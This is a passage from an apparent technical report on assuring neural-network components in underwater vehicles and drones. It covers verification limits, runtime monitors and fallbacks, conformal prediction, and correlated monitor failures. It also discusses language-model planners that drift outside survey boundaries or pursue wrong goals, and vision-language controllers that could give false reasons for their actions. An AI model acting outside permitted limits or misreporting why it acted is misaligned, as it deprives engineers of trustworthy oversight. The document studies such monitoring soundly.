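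Silt and glare also change images differently from small, independent pixel errors. A simple formula for haze replaces each pixel's brightness I with tI + c, where t is the share of light that gets through and c is the lamplight scattered back into the camera. With t = 0.7 and c = 36, a dark pixel rises from 20 to 50 and a bright one falls from 220 to 190. A proof that let every pixel change independently by up to 30 levels would cover this haze, but it would probably fail because it would also have to cover many patterns that never occur underwater.

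The developer can instead place the haze formula in front of the detector and let only t and c vary. The verification tool then has two inputs instead of thousands. This works well for uniform haze, but it doesn't cover drifting clouds of silt, and neither does the artificial haze that verifiers add to test images. Each new effect needs its own formula and its own check against real images.

Existing proofs over modelled changes are still modest. In one competition benchmark, a camera in an indoor scene moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the winning tool proved 93 of 100 properties. An AUV that sways by 10 cm moves 10,000 times as far. Another benchmark uses a generator to slant handwritten digits. Six tools answered all 72 questions about it, but their proofs, like the taxiing proof, cover only images the generator can produce.

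Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round each result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million leaves 100 million, so the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the answer. Guy Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex could not guarantee its results because of its own rounding. Ladner and colleagues used a single software version to check counterexamples, but an input very close to the boundary could still give a different result on other hardware.

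A developer can reduce this risk by proving that the property holds with a margin. In the lawn example, y is at least 0.167, so a rounding error of a millionth would not matter. Reducing the weights to 8 bits could cause much larger errors, so both the proof and the tests have to cover the reduced version. The competition's new format for questions also allows a property to involve two networks, so developers can ask whether the reduced network always agrees with the original. These methods do not protect against a memory fault that changes a weight in flight.

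The verification tool can also be wrong. The competition's organisers penalised 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Another tool reported proofs of all 200 properties of some small image networks, while the winner proved only 123. It received full points for these because nobody had found a counterexample, but lost points for ten answers elsewhere. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was developed in two months with an AI coding assistant. Its lack of penalties is encouraging, but a certifier would want stronger evidence. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

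When nobody can prove that the detector's error stays within a given limit, the developer can estimate how often it exceeds that limit. The developer replaces the detector with a probabilistic model of perception, based on how often the detector errs in different conditions, and then calculates the chance that the vehicle leaves its course. For large networks, some verification tools similarly use sampled results to give guarantees that hold only with a stated probability.

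Suppose the error of the AUV's detector exceeds the 0.5 m limit in one image in 10,000. At one image a second, a ten-hour dive would include 3.6 such errors on average. If silt makes them come in runs of ten, as it can with missed detections, about 30% of dives would include a run. Ten seconds of following a cable 3 m away could take the vehicle more than 3 m off course. The developer therefore needs to know how long the errors last as well as how often they occur, and only continuous recordings from real dives can show that.

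## Can monitors and fallbacks make up for an unproven component?

If a developer cannot prove that the AUV's detector will never mistake a cable for the pipe, they can still add a second program to stop the vehicle before it hits anything. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. An unproven controller normally steers the vehicle, while a trusted monitor checks whether the vehicle is approaching a dangerous state. If it is, a switch transfers control to a simple fallback, such as braking to a hover.

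The developer has to assure the monitor, the switch and the fallback thoroughly, but these can be short conventional programs. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this approach as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

### The aviation standard

The main aviation document on this architecture is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). ASTM, an American standards body, still listed this edition as active in March 2026. The standard calls the unproven part a complex function, which can be a neural network, a commercial product with no development records, or a human pilot. On US Air Force F-16s, for example, a collision avoidance system leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the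 ground, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back. That system contains no machine learning, so it is evidence for the architecture but not for monitoring a neural network.

ASTM adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor uses them. It rejects impossible values and compares readings with known physics. If the lidar height of the first MK30 at Pendleton dropped from 217 feet (66 m) to zero between two readings, an input manager could have rejected the zero, because no drone falls that fast.

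The designer also sets two limits. The outer limit is the edge of safe operation, and crossing it means the whole system has failed. Crossing the inner limit triggers the fallback early enough to keep the vehicle within the outer limit. This protection works only where a monitor can detect the danger and a fallback can deal with it. An AUV's echo sounder works as well under ice as in open water, but if the only fallback is to surface, the AUV has no protection under ice.

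For the delivery drone, this architecture might avoid the draft learning standard's limit of level C. The developer could build the monitor and fallback to level B by conventional methods, leave the network outside that boundary, and later retrain the network with less new approval work. But F3269 is not an approval, and ASTM noted in 2021 that authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

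ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to compensate for a poor controller. If a controller misbehaves once every ten hours and the monitor misses 1% of those events, the vehicle is in danger once every 1,000 hours. The vehicle would also spend much of its time in the fallback, unable to do its job, such as inspecting pipes or delivering parcels.

### How early the switch must act

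The monitor must switch to the fallback while the vehicle is still at least the safety case's stopping distance from an obstacle, plus the error in its estimated position. The stopping distance is vt + v² ÷ (2a), where v is speed, a is braking deceleration and t is the full delay from the sensor reading to the motors' response. A drone flying at 15 m/s with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 m/s² covers 4.5 m before it starts to brake and 22.5 m while braking, so it needs 27 m plus the allowance for position error. If the monitor waits one more second for confirmation, the drone needs another 15 m.

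The AUV is slower, but its position estimate may be inaccurate. The table is based on a monitor that compares this estimate with a chart. The AUV travels at 1.5 m/s, takes one second to react and slows at 0.25 m/s².

| Vehicle and charted obstacle | Delay | Braking | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, mast, with good satellite positioning | 4.5 m | 22.5 m | 3 m | 30 m |
| AUV, wellhead, 20 km into a dive, 0.1% error | 1.5 m | 4.5 m | 20 m | 26 m |
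| AUV, wellhead, 20 km into a dive, 1% error | 1.5 m | 4.5 m | 200 m | 206 m |

In the last case, position error makes up 97% of the distance. An AUV that must stay 206 m from every wellhead cannot inspect a pipe where it meets the wellhead.

The monitor should therefore measure the distance to a hazard directly where it can. If the AUV is sinking towards the seabed at 0.3 m/s, its altimeter is accurate to 0.2 m, and its delay and deceleration are the same as before, the switch can act as late as about 0.7 m above the seabed. A monitor that relied on a depth chart would be far less accurate. On a slope of 1 in 20, a 200 m error in horizontal position changes the expected depth by 10 m, which is too large an error for a vehicle flying 3 m above the bottom.

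After a successful stop, the monitor needs a rule for when to return control to the network. If it returns control as soon as the drone is 30 m from the mast, the network may steer the drone towards the mast again and trigger another stop. ASTM tells designers to prevent such rapid switching. One way is to return control only at a greater distance, such as 40 m.

### Monitoring a detector

A motion monitor compares a measured distance with a limit. Monitoring a detector is harder, because a simple program that could reliably tell a pipe from a cable would make the detector unnecessary. Perception monitors therefore look for indirect signs that the detector may be wrong.

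An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the training data. One common design trains a network to compress and rebuild images, then treats a poorly rebuilt image as unfamiliar. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) used this design and a related one in simulated driving and reported very few false alarms and short delays. The results were less reassuring in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021), where such a detector was used to trigger emergency stops on a small physical wheeled robot and succeeded 87.5% of the time.

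Unfamiliar inputs are also not always dangerous. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the movements were very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed up. For the AUV, missing a dangerous input matters more than flagging a safe one, because a cable that looks like a pipe may not register as unfamiliar.

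Lin and colleagues instead predict the vehicle's path over the next few seconds and calculate the smallest safety margin along it, such as the closest approach to an obstacle. Their monitor raises an alarm when that margin could fall below zero. It worked on simulated and model racing cars, but they assumed the monitor had error-free data on the map, the obstacles and the car's state. That assumption does not hold for an AUV whose obstacle data come from its detector.

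### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to calculate a range that should contain the next error with a chosen probability. For example, suppose the developer measures the detector's distance error on 99 images kept out of training and finds that the 95th smallest error is 0.4 m. The error on the next image is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so the chance that it is at most 0.4 m is at least 95%. This holds regardless of how the network works.

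The reasoning requires the 100 images to be exchangeable, meaning every order of them was equally likely. Consecutive images from a dive are not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before. Calibration images from clear water are not exchangeable with a new image from silt either. Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average. The guarantee is still met if silt affects 5% of images and the range is wrong in all of them and right in the rest.

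Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption by widening the range after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. Its guarantee covers the long-run share of misses. With a target of 5% and a typical adjustment size of 0.01, the actual share is guaranteed to be within 96 ÷ T of the target after T predictions. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point therefore takes 9,600 predictions, or 2 hours 40 minutes at one a second. The method also needs the right answer after each prediction. That answer is soon available for a vehicle's predicted path, but may never be available for a crack it missed.

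### Checking one sensor against another

Comparing sensors avoids some of these problems. The AUV can estimate its distance from the pipe using the pipe's width in the camera image, measure the same distance with sonar, and treat both measurements as unreliable if they differ by more than a metre. With two sensors, the monitor can detect that one is wrong but not which. Most aircraft carry three or four copies of important equipment so that the majority can outvote a faulty one.

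Agreement between the camera and the sonar can also be misleading. If the AUV is following a cable about as wide as the pipe, the two will agree because both correctly measure the distance to the cable.

A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. The proof that the AUV stays within 1 m of the pipe's line assumed that the detector's error never exceeded 0.5 m. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) monitors such assumptions on a simulated underwater vehicle that a neural network steers along a pipeline. One monitor tracks many guesses of the vehicle's position and heading and compares them with the sensor readings. If the readings stop fitting the model used in the proof, the developer can no longer rely on the proof for that part of the dive.

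### The BlueROV2 experiments

That vehicle came from a challenge problem set by the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) worked on a similar task with a simulated BlueROV2 in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*. They monitored a network that diagnoses faulty thrusters. Once a second, the network takes in the commands to the six thrusters, their rotation speeds and the commanded turn, and outputs one of 22 states, such as a particular thruster at 60 to 70% efficiency. The vehicle then reduces or cuts the power to the opposite thruster to balance the loss, so a wrong diagnosis could disable a healthy thruster.

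The monitor uses conformal prediction to calculate how well the readings fit the chosen state and how poorly they fit the others. It combines the two measures into a score and rejects the diagnosis if that score is below a threshold.

Stojcsics and colleagues report that this raised recall from 84.05% to 98.37%, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of the network's diagnoses that were correct. The second seems to be the share of those correct diagnoses that the monitor accepted, because the published numbers then fit together exactly. It cannot be the share of accepted diagnoses that were correct. The monitor rejected only 12.54% of diagnoses, and 98.37% of the rest would be more correct diagnoses than the network produced. On the reading that fits, 10,000 diagnoses divide as follows.

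| Network's diagnosis | Monitor accepted | Monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,268 | 137 |
| Wrong | 478 | 1,117 |

The monitor detected 70% of the wrong diagnoses and raised a false alarm on 1.6% of the correct ones. The error rate among the diagnoses that the vehicle acted on fell from 16% to 5.5%. This was far better than using the network's own confidence score, which rejected 81% of all diagnoses at the threshold tested. However, the monitor still missed 30% of the errors, far more than a monitor with a 1% miss rate would.

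The vehicle took 2.42 seconds on average to respond to a fault, and 8.37 seconds for the slowest type, a mild loss of power in one rear thruster. Without the diagnosis system, it failed to finish 27 of 60 missions and strayed an average of 5.75 m from the planned path. The system cut that distance to about 1.7 m, close to that of a vehicle with no faults, but the vehicle still failed every mission in which either rear thruster fell to 41% efficiency.

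When the monitor rejects a diagnosis, the software assumes that the thrusters are healthy. This is reasonable if a better reading arrives a second later, but dangerous if the monitor rejects several diagnoses in a row. All of these results come from simulation.

### Neural networks in flight

Published measurements of runtime assurance in flight are scarce. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a system developed by Boeing and his employer, Collins Aerospace. A neural network on a test aircraft planned a route around another aircraft, and a conventional planner produced a backup route. A monitor predicted where both aircraft would go under each plan and chose which one to use. The demonstration included encounters from several angles, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

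The deliberate defect is the most informative test because it makes the monitor act, so engineers do not have to wait for a rare failure. Formal analysis of the Boeing network also found a real fault: the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. The talk summary *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* says that the flight used runtime assurance to "guarantee" that the network showed no unintended behaviour. But Cofer gives no response time and no rate of missed conflicts or false alarms, so the flight shows that the system can work but not how often it does. The system took the other aircraft's position from its radio broadcasts, so the network, the monitor and the backup planner would probably all have missed an aircraft that did not broadcast.

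NASA has flown monitors on small drones. Ancel (2024) describes tests of software that assesses risk in real time, runs independently of the unproven autopilot and can start an emergency response itself or through the pilot. Researchers use other safeguards alongside such software. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a planned test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. The plan allows only daylight flights and scenarios already tried in simulation, and a safety pilot stays ready to take control.

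### When both safeguards fail together

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a network may still contain surprises, but that the architecture prevents them from affecting safety. The usual calculation supports this. If a component fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of failures, the vehicle is in danger at a rate of

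10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

This assumes that the failures that fool the network are no harder for the monitor to detect than any others. If 10% of them defeat both, the rate is

10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

or about 11 times higher. A better monitor would hardly help. Cutting its independent misses from 1% to 0.01% lowers the rate by only 8%, whereas cutting the shared failures from 10% to 1% lowers it by more than 80%.

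The network and the monitor may fail together because they use the same camera, battery or training images, or because the engineer who designed both overlooked the same hazard. Using separate teams does not remove the problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

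Checking a component with a different method helps more than checking it with a copy. For example, an echo sounder is a better check on the AUV's camera than a second camera. Cofer used several different monitors on a network that taxis an aircraft, and reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the aircraft stayed safe despite defects in the network.

Measuring the overlap takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1% of real failures, the developer needs about 300 failures, all of them detected. At one failure per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 300,000 hours, as long as demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour without a monitor. The developer can save time by deliberately causing failures, as Collins Aerospace did, but then has to show that they resemble the ones that will happen at sea.

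### The cost of a false alarm

A more sensitive monitor misses less but raises more false alarms. At one image a second, a ten-hour dive has 36,000 images, so a false alarm rate of 1% per image would give 360 false alarms. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut this to about one false alarm every 28 dives if the errors were independent. They aren't independent when silt affects many images in a row, so the real rate would be higher.

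The harm from an alarm depends on how the vehicle responds. Suppose an AUV without a monitor would be lost to a collision once in 1,000 hours. A monitor is added that detects 99% of these dangers, raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, and makes the vehicle ascend after every alarm. The chances of loss during an ascent are invented.

| Place | Chance of loss in an ascent | Losses per 1,000 hours without monitor | With monitor |
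|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.1% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Under an ice shelf | 50% | 1 | 5.5 |

The monitor makes the vehicle nearly 50 times safer in open water but more than five times as likely to be lost under ice. To avoid increasing the risk of loss under ice, it could raise no more than about one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

False alarms do less harm when the response to them is milder. When the pipe-tracking sonar's readings become unfamiliar, Stojcsics and colleagues' vehicle first slows down and then, if the readings get worse, stops using the network's estimate of the pipe's position. It waits 120 seconds before declaring the pipe lost, because a buried section looks the same as a lost pipe. But an AUV that kept moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 180 m in that time.

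A delivery drone has less time to respond gradually. If one flight in 1,000 ended in a needless emergency landing, a service with 6,000 flights a day would make six such landings daily, each with some risk to people on the ground. The F-16 system limits false alarms by waiting until after a human pilot would have reacted. The drone in the earlier calculation cannot wait beyond 27 m, so it needs a more accurate monitor.

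### Language models as planners

Some researchers now let a large language model, or a related model that also takes images, plan what a vehicle does. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) describe the usual loop, in which the model observes the situation, reasons about its goal, acts, and updates its memory. They warn that errors can build up over many rounds and that some actions cannot be undone. They find that developers rarely combine such systems with formal verification and runtime monitoring.

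A conventional monitor can limit much of the damage without analysing the model. It can cap the vehicle's speed, keep it away from obstacles and hold it inside a permitted area. It can also order a return while there is still enough energy, provided it allows for the conditions. An AUV that moves at 1.5 m/s through the water needs 50% more energy to get home against a 0.5 m/s current than in still water.

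*DREAM* (2025) tested a reasoning model as the survey planner for a BlueROV2. Without the researchers' added framework, the model covered only 60% of a simulated shipwreck and sometimes drifted outside the survey boundary. A monitor could have stopped the drifting but would not have caught the incomplete coverage, which breaks no limit on speed, area or energy. With the framework, the planner covered the whole wreck in 27.5% fewer steps. The real-world trial was much simpler, with oyster shells and a pipe in a tank.

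A wrong goal is even harder to detect. If a language model misreads the delivery instructions, the drone can fly to the neighbour's house at a legal height, avoid every wire and put the parcel down gently. An AUV can follow a disused pipe 50 m from the right one and return with a full set of sharp images. A monitor can detect either mistake only if it has its own record of the goal and can measure whether the vehicle has reached it. For the drone, conventional software can take the coordinates from the customer's order and reject any other destination. The AUV's monitor can compare its track with the chart, but if the position error is 200 m, it cannot distinguish the two pipes.

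The developer can also restrict the model to a list of approved tasks, which rules out some wrong goals but makes the language model less useful. Alternatively, a person can read the plan before the AUV is launched, but if the model rewrites the plan during the dive, the new version may have to fit into a 30-byte message for a person to check it.

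## How can a vehicle explain its behaviour, and is the explanation true?

Suppose the pipeline AUV is following a straight survey line when, at 14:07, it turns left, then returns to the line 90 seconds later. The chart shows nothing in its way. The detector had reported an obstacle 9 m ahead, but the sonar image from that moment shows only a ridge of sand and its shadow. Engineers could explain the turn in at least six ways, and the table gives an invented result for each.

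| Method | Question | Result for this turn | Can it run on board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | What happened, and in what order? | 14:07:03 obstacle at 9 m; 14:07:04 new route; 14:07:05 left turn | Yes |
| Planner's goals and constraints | Why this action and not another? | Obstacle ahead, pipe on the right | Yes |
| Counterfactual | What would have kept the vehicle on its line? | An obstacle score below 0.7 | Simple ones; full simulations have to wait |
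| Saliency map | Which parts of the image affected the score? | The ridge's shadow | Fast methods only |
| Shapley values | How much did each input add to the prediction? | Obstacle report 0.60, cross-current 0.30 | Yes, with a few inputs |
| Surrogate model | What simple rule reproduces the choice? | If there is an obstacle, leave the line | Yes |

### The log and the planner

An event log is faithful to the events it contains, but it omits anything nobody chose to record, and the order of two events does not prove that one caused the other. Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, describe sea trials in which a payload program restarts, the acoustic link weakens and the velocity sensor briefly loses the seabed. Each fault is manageable alone, but someone has to work out which came first and what it caused. Celi and colleagues, who work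 at a NATO research centre, think language models could help by writing a chronology and ranking the possible faults, though they argue from experience and report no experiment. They also warn that these models are weak at the reasoning about causes and time that this task requires.

Explanations from goals and constraints draw on the data the planner used. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a rover that is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when its software interprets sensor data as an obstacle and diverts it to waypoint C. The software keeps the sensor data, the resulting belief (a stored statement that there is an obstacle) and the rule against collisions, so it can give all three as its reason and attach a picture of the supposed obstacle. For the AUV, an explanation like this would be faithful but incomplete. It would correctly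 attribute the turn to a reported obstacle, but the planner has no information about why the detector reported one.

A full list of goals and beliefs can be long. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shortens it by explaining why a program chose one action instead of a particular alternative and leaving out the goals and conditions that do not distinguish the two. In one example, a coffee-fetching agent has six reasons for picking up its own staff card, but only two for picking it up instead of a colleague's. Those two are that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. If an engineer asks why the AUV turned left instead of right, the software can leave out the obstacle, which was a reason for either turn, and report only that the pipe was on the right.

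A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different action. Engineers can find one for the AUV's planner by lowering the obstacle score and rerunning the code until the vehicle stays on its line. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) let a language model run such tests in a driving simulator. The model can remove a car or make a car turn at a chosen moment, and it uses the results to write its explanation. In ten scenarios with five language models, this raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7%. Another language model judged the correctness, so the result is weak evidence that the explanations were true.

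Counterfactuals can also mislead when an action has more than one sufficient cause. If the camera and the sonar had both detected the obstacle, the vehicle would still have turned if either detection were removed. An engineer who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered.

### Saliency maps and Shapley values

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect the detector's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Calculating it takes about as long as running the network a few times, so an AUV could do it for every unusual image. But the gradient can miss the main cause. Suppose the obstacle score rises with the darkness of the shadow until it reaches its maximum of 1, and this shadow is twice as dark as it needs to be to reach that maximum. Lightening the shadow slightly would leave the score at 1,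 so the gradient is zero, even though removing the shadow would reduce the score to 0.

LIME, another common method, avoids this by making larger changes. It divides the image into patches, hides random sets of them, runs the network on each altered image, and fits a simple linear formula that relates the hidden patches to the score. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) reports that this took 5 to 6 seconds per sonar image with 100 altered copies and 53 to 67 seconds with 1,000, on a machine with a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, the operators of an AUV that takes five images a second would have to wait until after recovery to run LIME.

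Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the change in the model's prediction. The value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. With two inputs, both weights are ½.

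Suppose a model predicts the chance that the AUV will leave its line. The prediction is 5% with no inputs known, 45% with only the obstacle report, 15% with only the cross-current, and 95% with both. Then

obstacle report: ½(0.45 − 0.05) + ½(0.95 − 0.15) = 0.60

cross-current: ½(0.15 − 0.05) + ½(0.95 − 0.45) = 0.30.

The two values add up to 0.90, the whole rise from 5% to 95%. But an engineer who reads 0.30 for the current may overestimate its effect alone, which is 0.10. The other 0.20 is half of the 0.40 that appears only when both inputs are present. With n inputs, the calculation covers 2ⁿ sets, which is 32 for five inputs and about 10²⁴⁴² for the 8,112 input numbers of the reduced YOLO detector in the verification competition. For images, programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of the sets or group the pixels into patches.

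### A surrogate for a marine vehicle's decisions

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. In 2023, Gavriilidis and colleagues built surrogates for software from SeeByte, which makes autonomy systems for marine vehicles. They wanted a method that needs little knowledge of the underlying software, because companies keep adding behaviours and someone would otherwise have to keep rewriting the explanation program.

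Gavriilidis and colleagues ran ten simulated missions, averaging 22.5 minutes, and collected 5,056 instances with five features each: whether a plan was ready, the current objective, the type of progress, whether the objective was unchanged, and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. The surrogate model uses these features to predict which of six behaviours the vehicle is carrying out, such as surveying, moving between areas or avoiding an obstacle. A decision tree with at most 15 end points was correct 89.8% of the time, and a neural network 89.9%. They chose the tree because people can read it.

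They then tested the tree on 1,331 instances from a trial on the Charles River in Boston, and it was 99% accurate. This does not show that the tree works better on real vehicles than in simulation, because holding position, one of the behaviours it had confused with others in the simulator, did not occur in the trial. Both vehicles were also surface craft, so the trial did not test the conditions of a dive.

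Gavriilidis and colleagues illustrate the method with four explanations from one mission, one of which is false. The vehicle had already started its survey, but the feature for the type of progress had not yet been updated, so the surrogate tree predicted the wrong behaviour and the program explained that behaviour. They suspect that errors like this occur because the tree lacks some internal state of the vehicle's software. Four examples are too few to estimate how often explanations are false.

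The false explanation came with a false prediction, so comparing the prediction with the vehicle's actual behaviour would have revealed it. Other cases are harder to detect. Gavriilidis and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for the tree, and these sometimes indicated different causes from the tree's branches. When the vehicle was heading to the launch point, the tree used three features, while the Shapley values singled out the current objective. The prediction was correct, so checking it against the vehicle's behaviour could not show which explanation an operator should receive, and neither explanation necessarily describes what drove SeeByte's software.

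A surrogate can therefore predict behaviour well and still identify the wrong cause. Suppose the AUV leaves its line whenever its velocity sensor loses the seabed, but the surrogate has no input from that sensor. Silt causes the loss, and in 95 of 100 cases it also causes a false obstacle report. The surrogate will attribute departures to obstacle reports, so it will predict 95 of the 100 departures and give the wrong cause for all 95. Engineers who believed this explanation would retrain the obstacle detector, and the AUV would keep leaving its line. They could find the error by simulating an obstacle report while the velocity sensor was working and checking whether the AUV stayed on its line.

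### Sonar classifiers since 2024

Much of the later underwater work has been on classifiers, where engineers want to know whether a network recognises the object or its background. Natarajan and Nambiar's network was 98.2% accurate across six classes of sonar image and scored 100% on mines, fish and people. But for some images in those classes, LIME marked regions that did not match the object. They attribute this to the training data. The "human" class began with only 34 images, and they added altered copies to bring it to 498 before separating out the test images. The 75 test images in this class therefore almost certainly had near-copies in the training set, which could explain the perfect score.

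Basha and Nambiar (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image Classification*, looked for the same kind of problem in a network that classified about 2,500 real and simulated sonar images with 99% accuracy. LIME showed that the network relied heavily on the seabed. They retrained it with an extra penalty that pulls images of the same object together in its internal representation and pushes them away from images of bare seabed. Accuracy stayed at 99%, with 83 of 84 planes classified correctly instead of 81, but LIME now marked the objects.

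This shows why engineers might want explanations even if the operator never sees one. (In *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), heat maps did not improve mine-hunting operators' classifications.) A test score of 99% could not distinguish a network that relied on the seabed from one that didn't. However, Basha and Nambiar had also tuned LIME for the task and judged the maps by eye. Testing both networks on familiar objects on an unfamiliar seabed would give stronger evidence.

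Engineers can sometimes check an explanation independently against physics. *Explainable underwater target recognition models* (Xu, Jia and Qin, 2025) describes work on ship noise in which heat maps showed one network responding to the steady tones of a propeller and another to the broadband noise of collapsing bubbles. An engineer can calculate the frequencies at which a propeller's tones should appear and compare them with the heat map. Most classifiers output only a label and a score, and *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) argues that they should also describe the acoustic evidence, with help from language models. Such a description would be easier to read than a heat map, but it could also be false.

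### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A deletion test hides pixels in the order of importance given by an explanation map and measures how quickly the network's score falls. Suppose the obstacle score is 0.9, and hiding a quarter of the image at a time in the map's order gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The average height of that curve is 0.24. If hiding pixels in random order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the average is 0.54. The map has therefore found pixels that matter to the network. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, so a faithful map makes the score rise quickly.

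In sonar images, objects on the seabed block sound and leave dark shadows, so a tester who blacks out a patch may add evidence of an object. Filling the patch with nearby seabed texture is safer, but it would favour a network that has learned to rely on the seabed.

Van Looy's master's dissertation, *Can we trust this prediction?* (2025), applied both tests to 20 sonar images, using a weak network and a more accurate one. It compared LIME with Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, two methods that build a heat map from the network's internal features. All three methods gave more faithful maps for the more accurate network. Twenty images are too few to establish a general pattern, but if the result holds more widely, explanations are least reliable for the networks that engineers most need to diagnose.

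A randomisation check replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and draws the map again. This removes what the network learned about obstacles, so a faithful map should change completely. If the map still outlines the sand ridge, the method is only finding edges in the image. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in 2018 and found that some popular methods produced similar maps even with much of the network randomised. A person judging maps by eye would probably have preferred those methods, because a neat outline looks convincing.

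Stability tests change the input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. If the detector gives the same score to two images taken a fifth of a second apart, but the map jumps from the ridge to a corner of the frame, an engineer should trust neither map. LIME can give different maps for the same image because it hides patches at random. But stability does not prove faithfulness, since a program that always explained a turn with "obstacle ahead", whatever the real cause, would be perfectly stable.

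Written explanations need similar tests. *UnderwaterVLA* (2025) describes an AUV steered by a model that turns images and instructions into actions, and calls the system interpretable. In real trials, the vehicle went to an object in four of five runs and through a tunnel in four of five. Those figures measure task success, and a model could complete every task while giving false reasons for its actions. If the stated reason for a turn is an obstacle, an engineer can edit the obstacle out of the image and run the model again. If the command stays the same, the obstacle was probably not the reason, unless something else would have caused the turn on its own.

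Comparable studies of learned drone controllers are hard to find. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) calculates input gradients for a learned agent that steers a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. When the aircraft is near the zone, the zone's coordinates have the largest gradients. This is plausible, but gradients depend on units. Measuring the distance to the target in kilometres instead of metres makes its gradient 1,000 times larger without changing the aircraft's behaviour, so ranking inputs by gradient means little unless they share a sensible scale. Moving the zone in the simulator and measuring the change in course would be a more direct test.

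### Should the model be interpretable from the start?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main argument is that a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always matched the original model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one input in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, particularly when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities.

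The decision tree in the surrogate study almost matched the neural network, which supports her last point. But programmers wrote the rules being approximated, so the approximation may be unnecessary. If SeeByte's engineers built explanations into the planner, those explanations could report the rule the planner actually applied. The engineers would have to maintain that code through every update, which Gavriilidis and colleagues wanted to avoid, but a faithful explanation may be worth the effort.

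Rudin's case for interpretable models is weaker for perception. According to Xu and colleagues, such models struggle with complex data such as underwater sound, which is distorted by echoes and reverberation. A sonar image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 numbers, and no single pixel means "obstacle". A short decision tree over pixels would be readable but probably useless. Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, so a person can inspect the matches. But the network still learns what counts as similar, and it may match two patches for a reason the person cannot see.

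Some designs make part of the recognition process readable. *A Novel Context-Adaptive Fusion of Shadow and Highlight Regions* (2025) describes a classifier that separates a sonar image into the bright echo from an object and the shadow behind it, then uses two small networks, one for the shadow alone and one for both regions. An engineer could see how much weight the classifier gave to the shadow. That would be a useful clue in the case of the sand ridge, although the networks themselves are still opaque.

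For the pipeline AUV, the sensible compromise is to keep the planner readable and allow only the detector to be opaque. The explanation of how the obstacle report led to the turn would then be exact, and engineers would need saliency maps and faithfulness tests only for the report itself.

### Explaining a turn in 30 bytes

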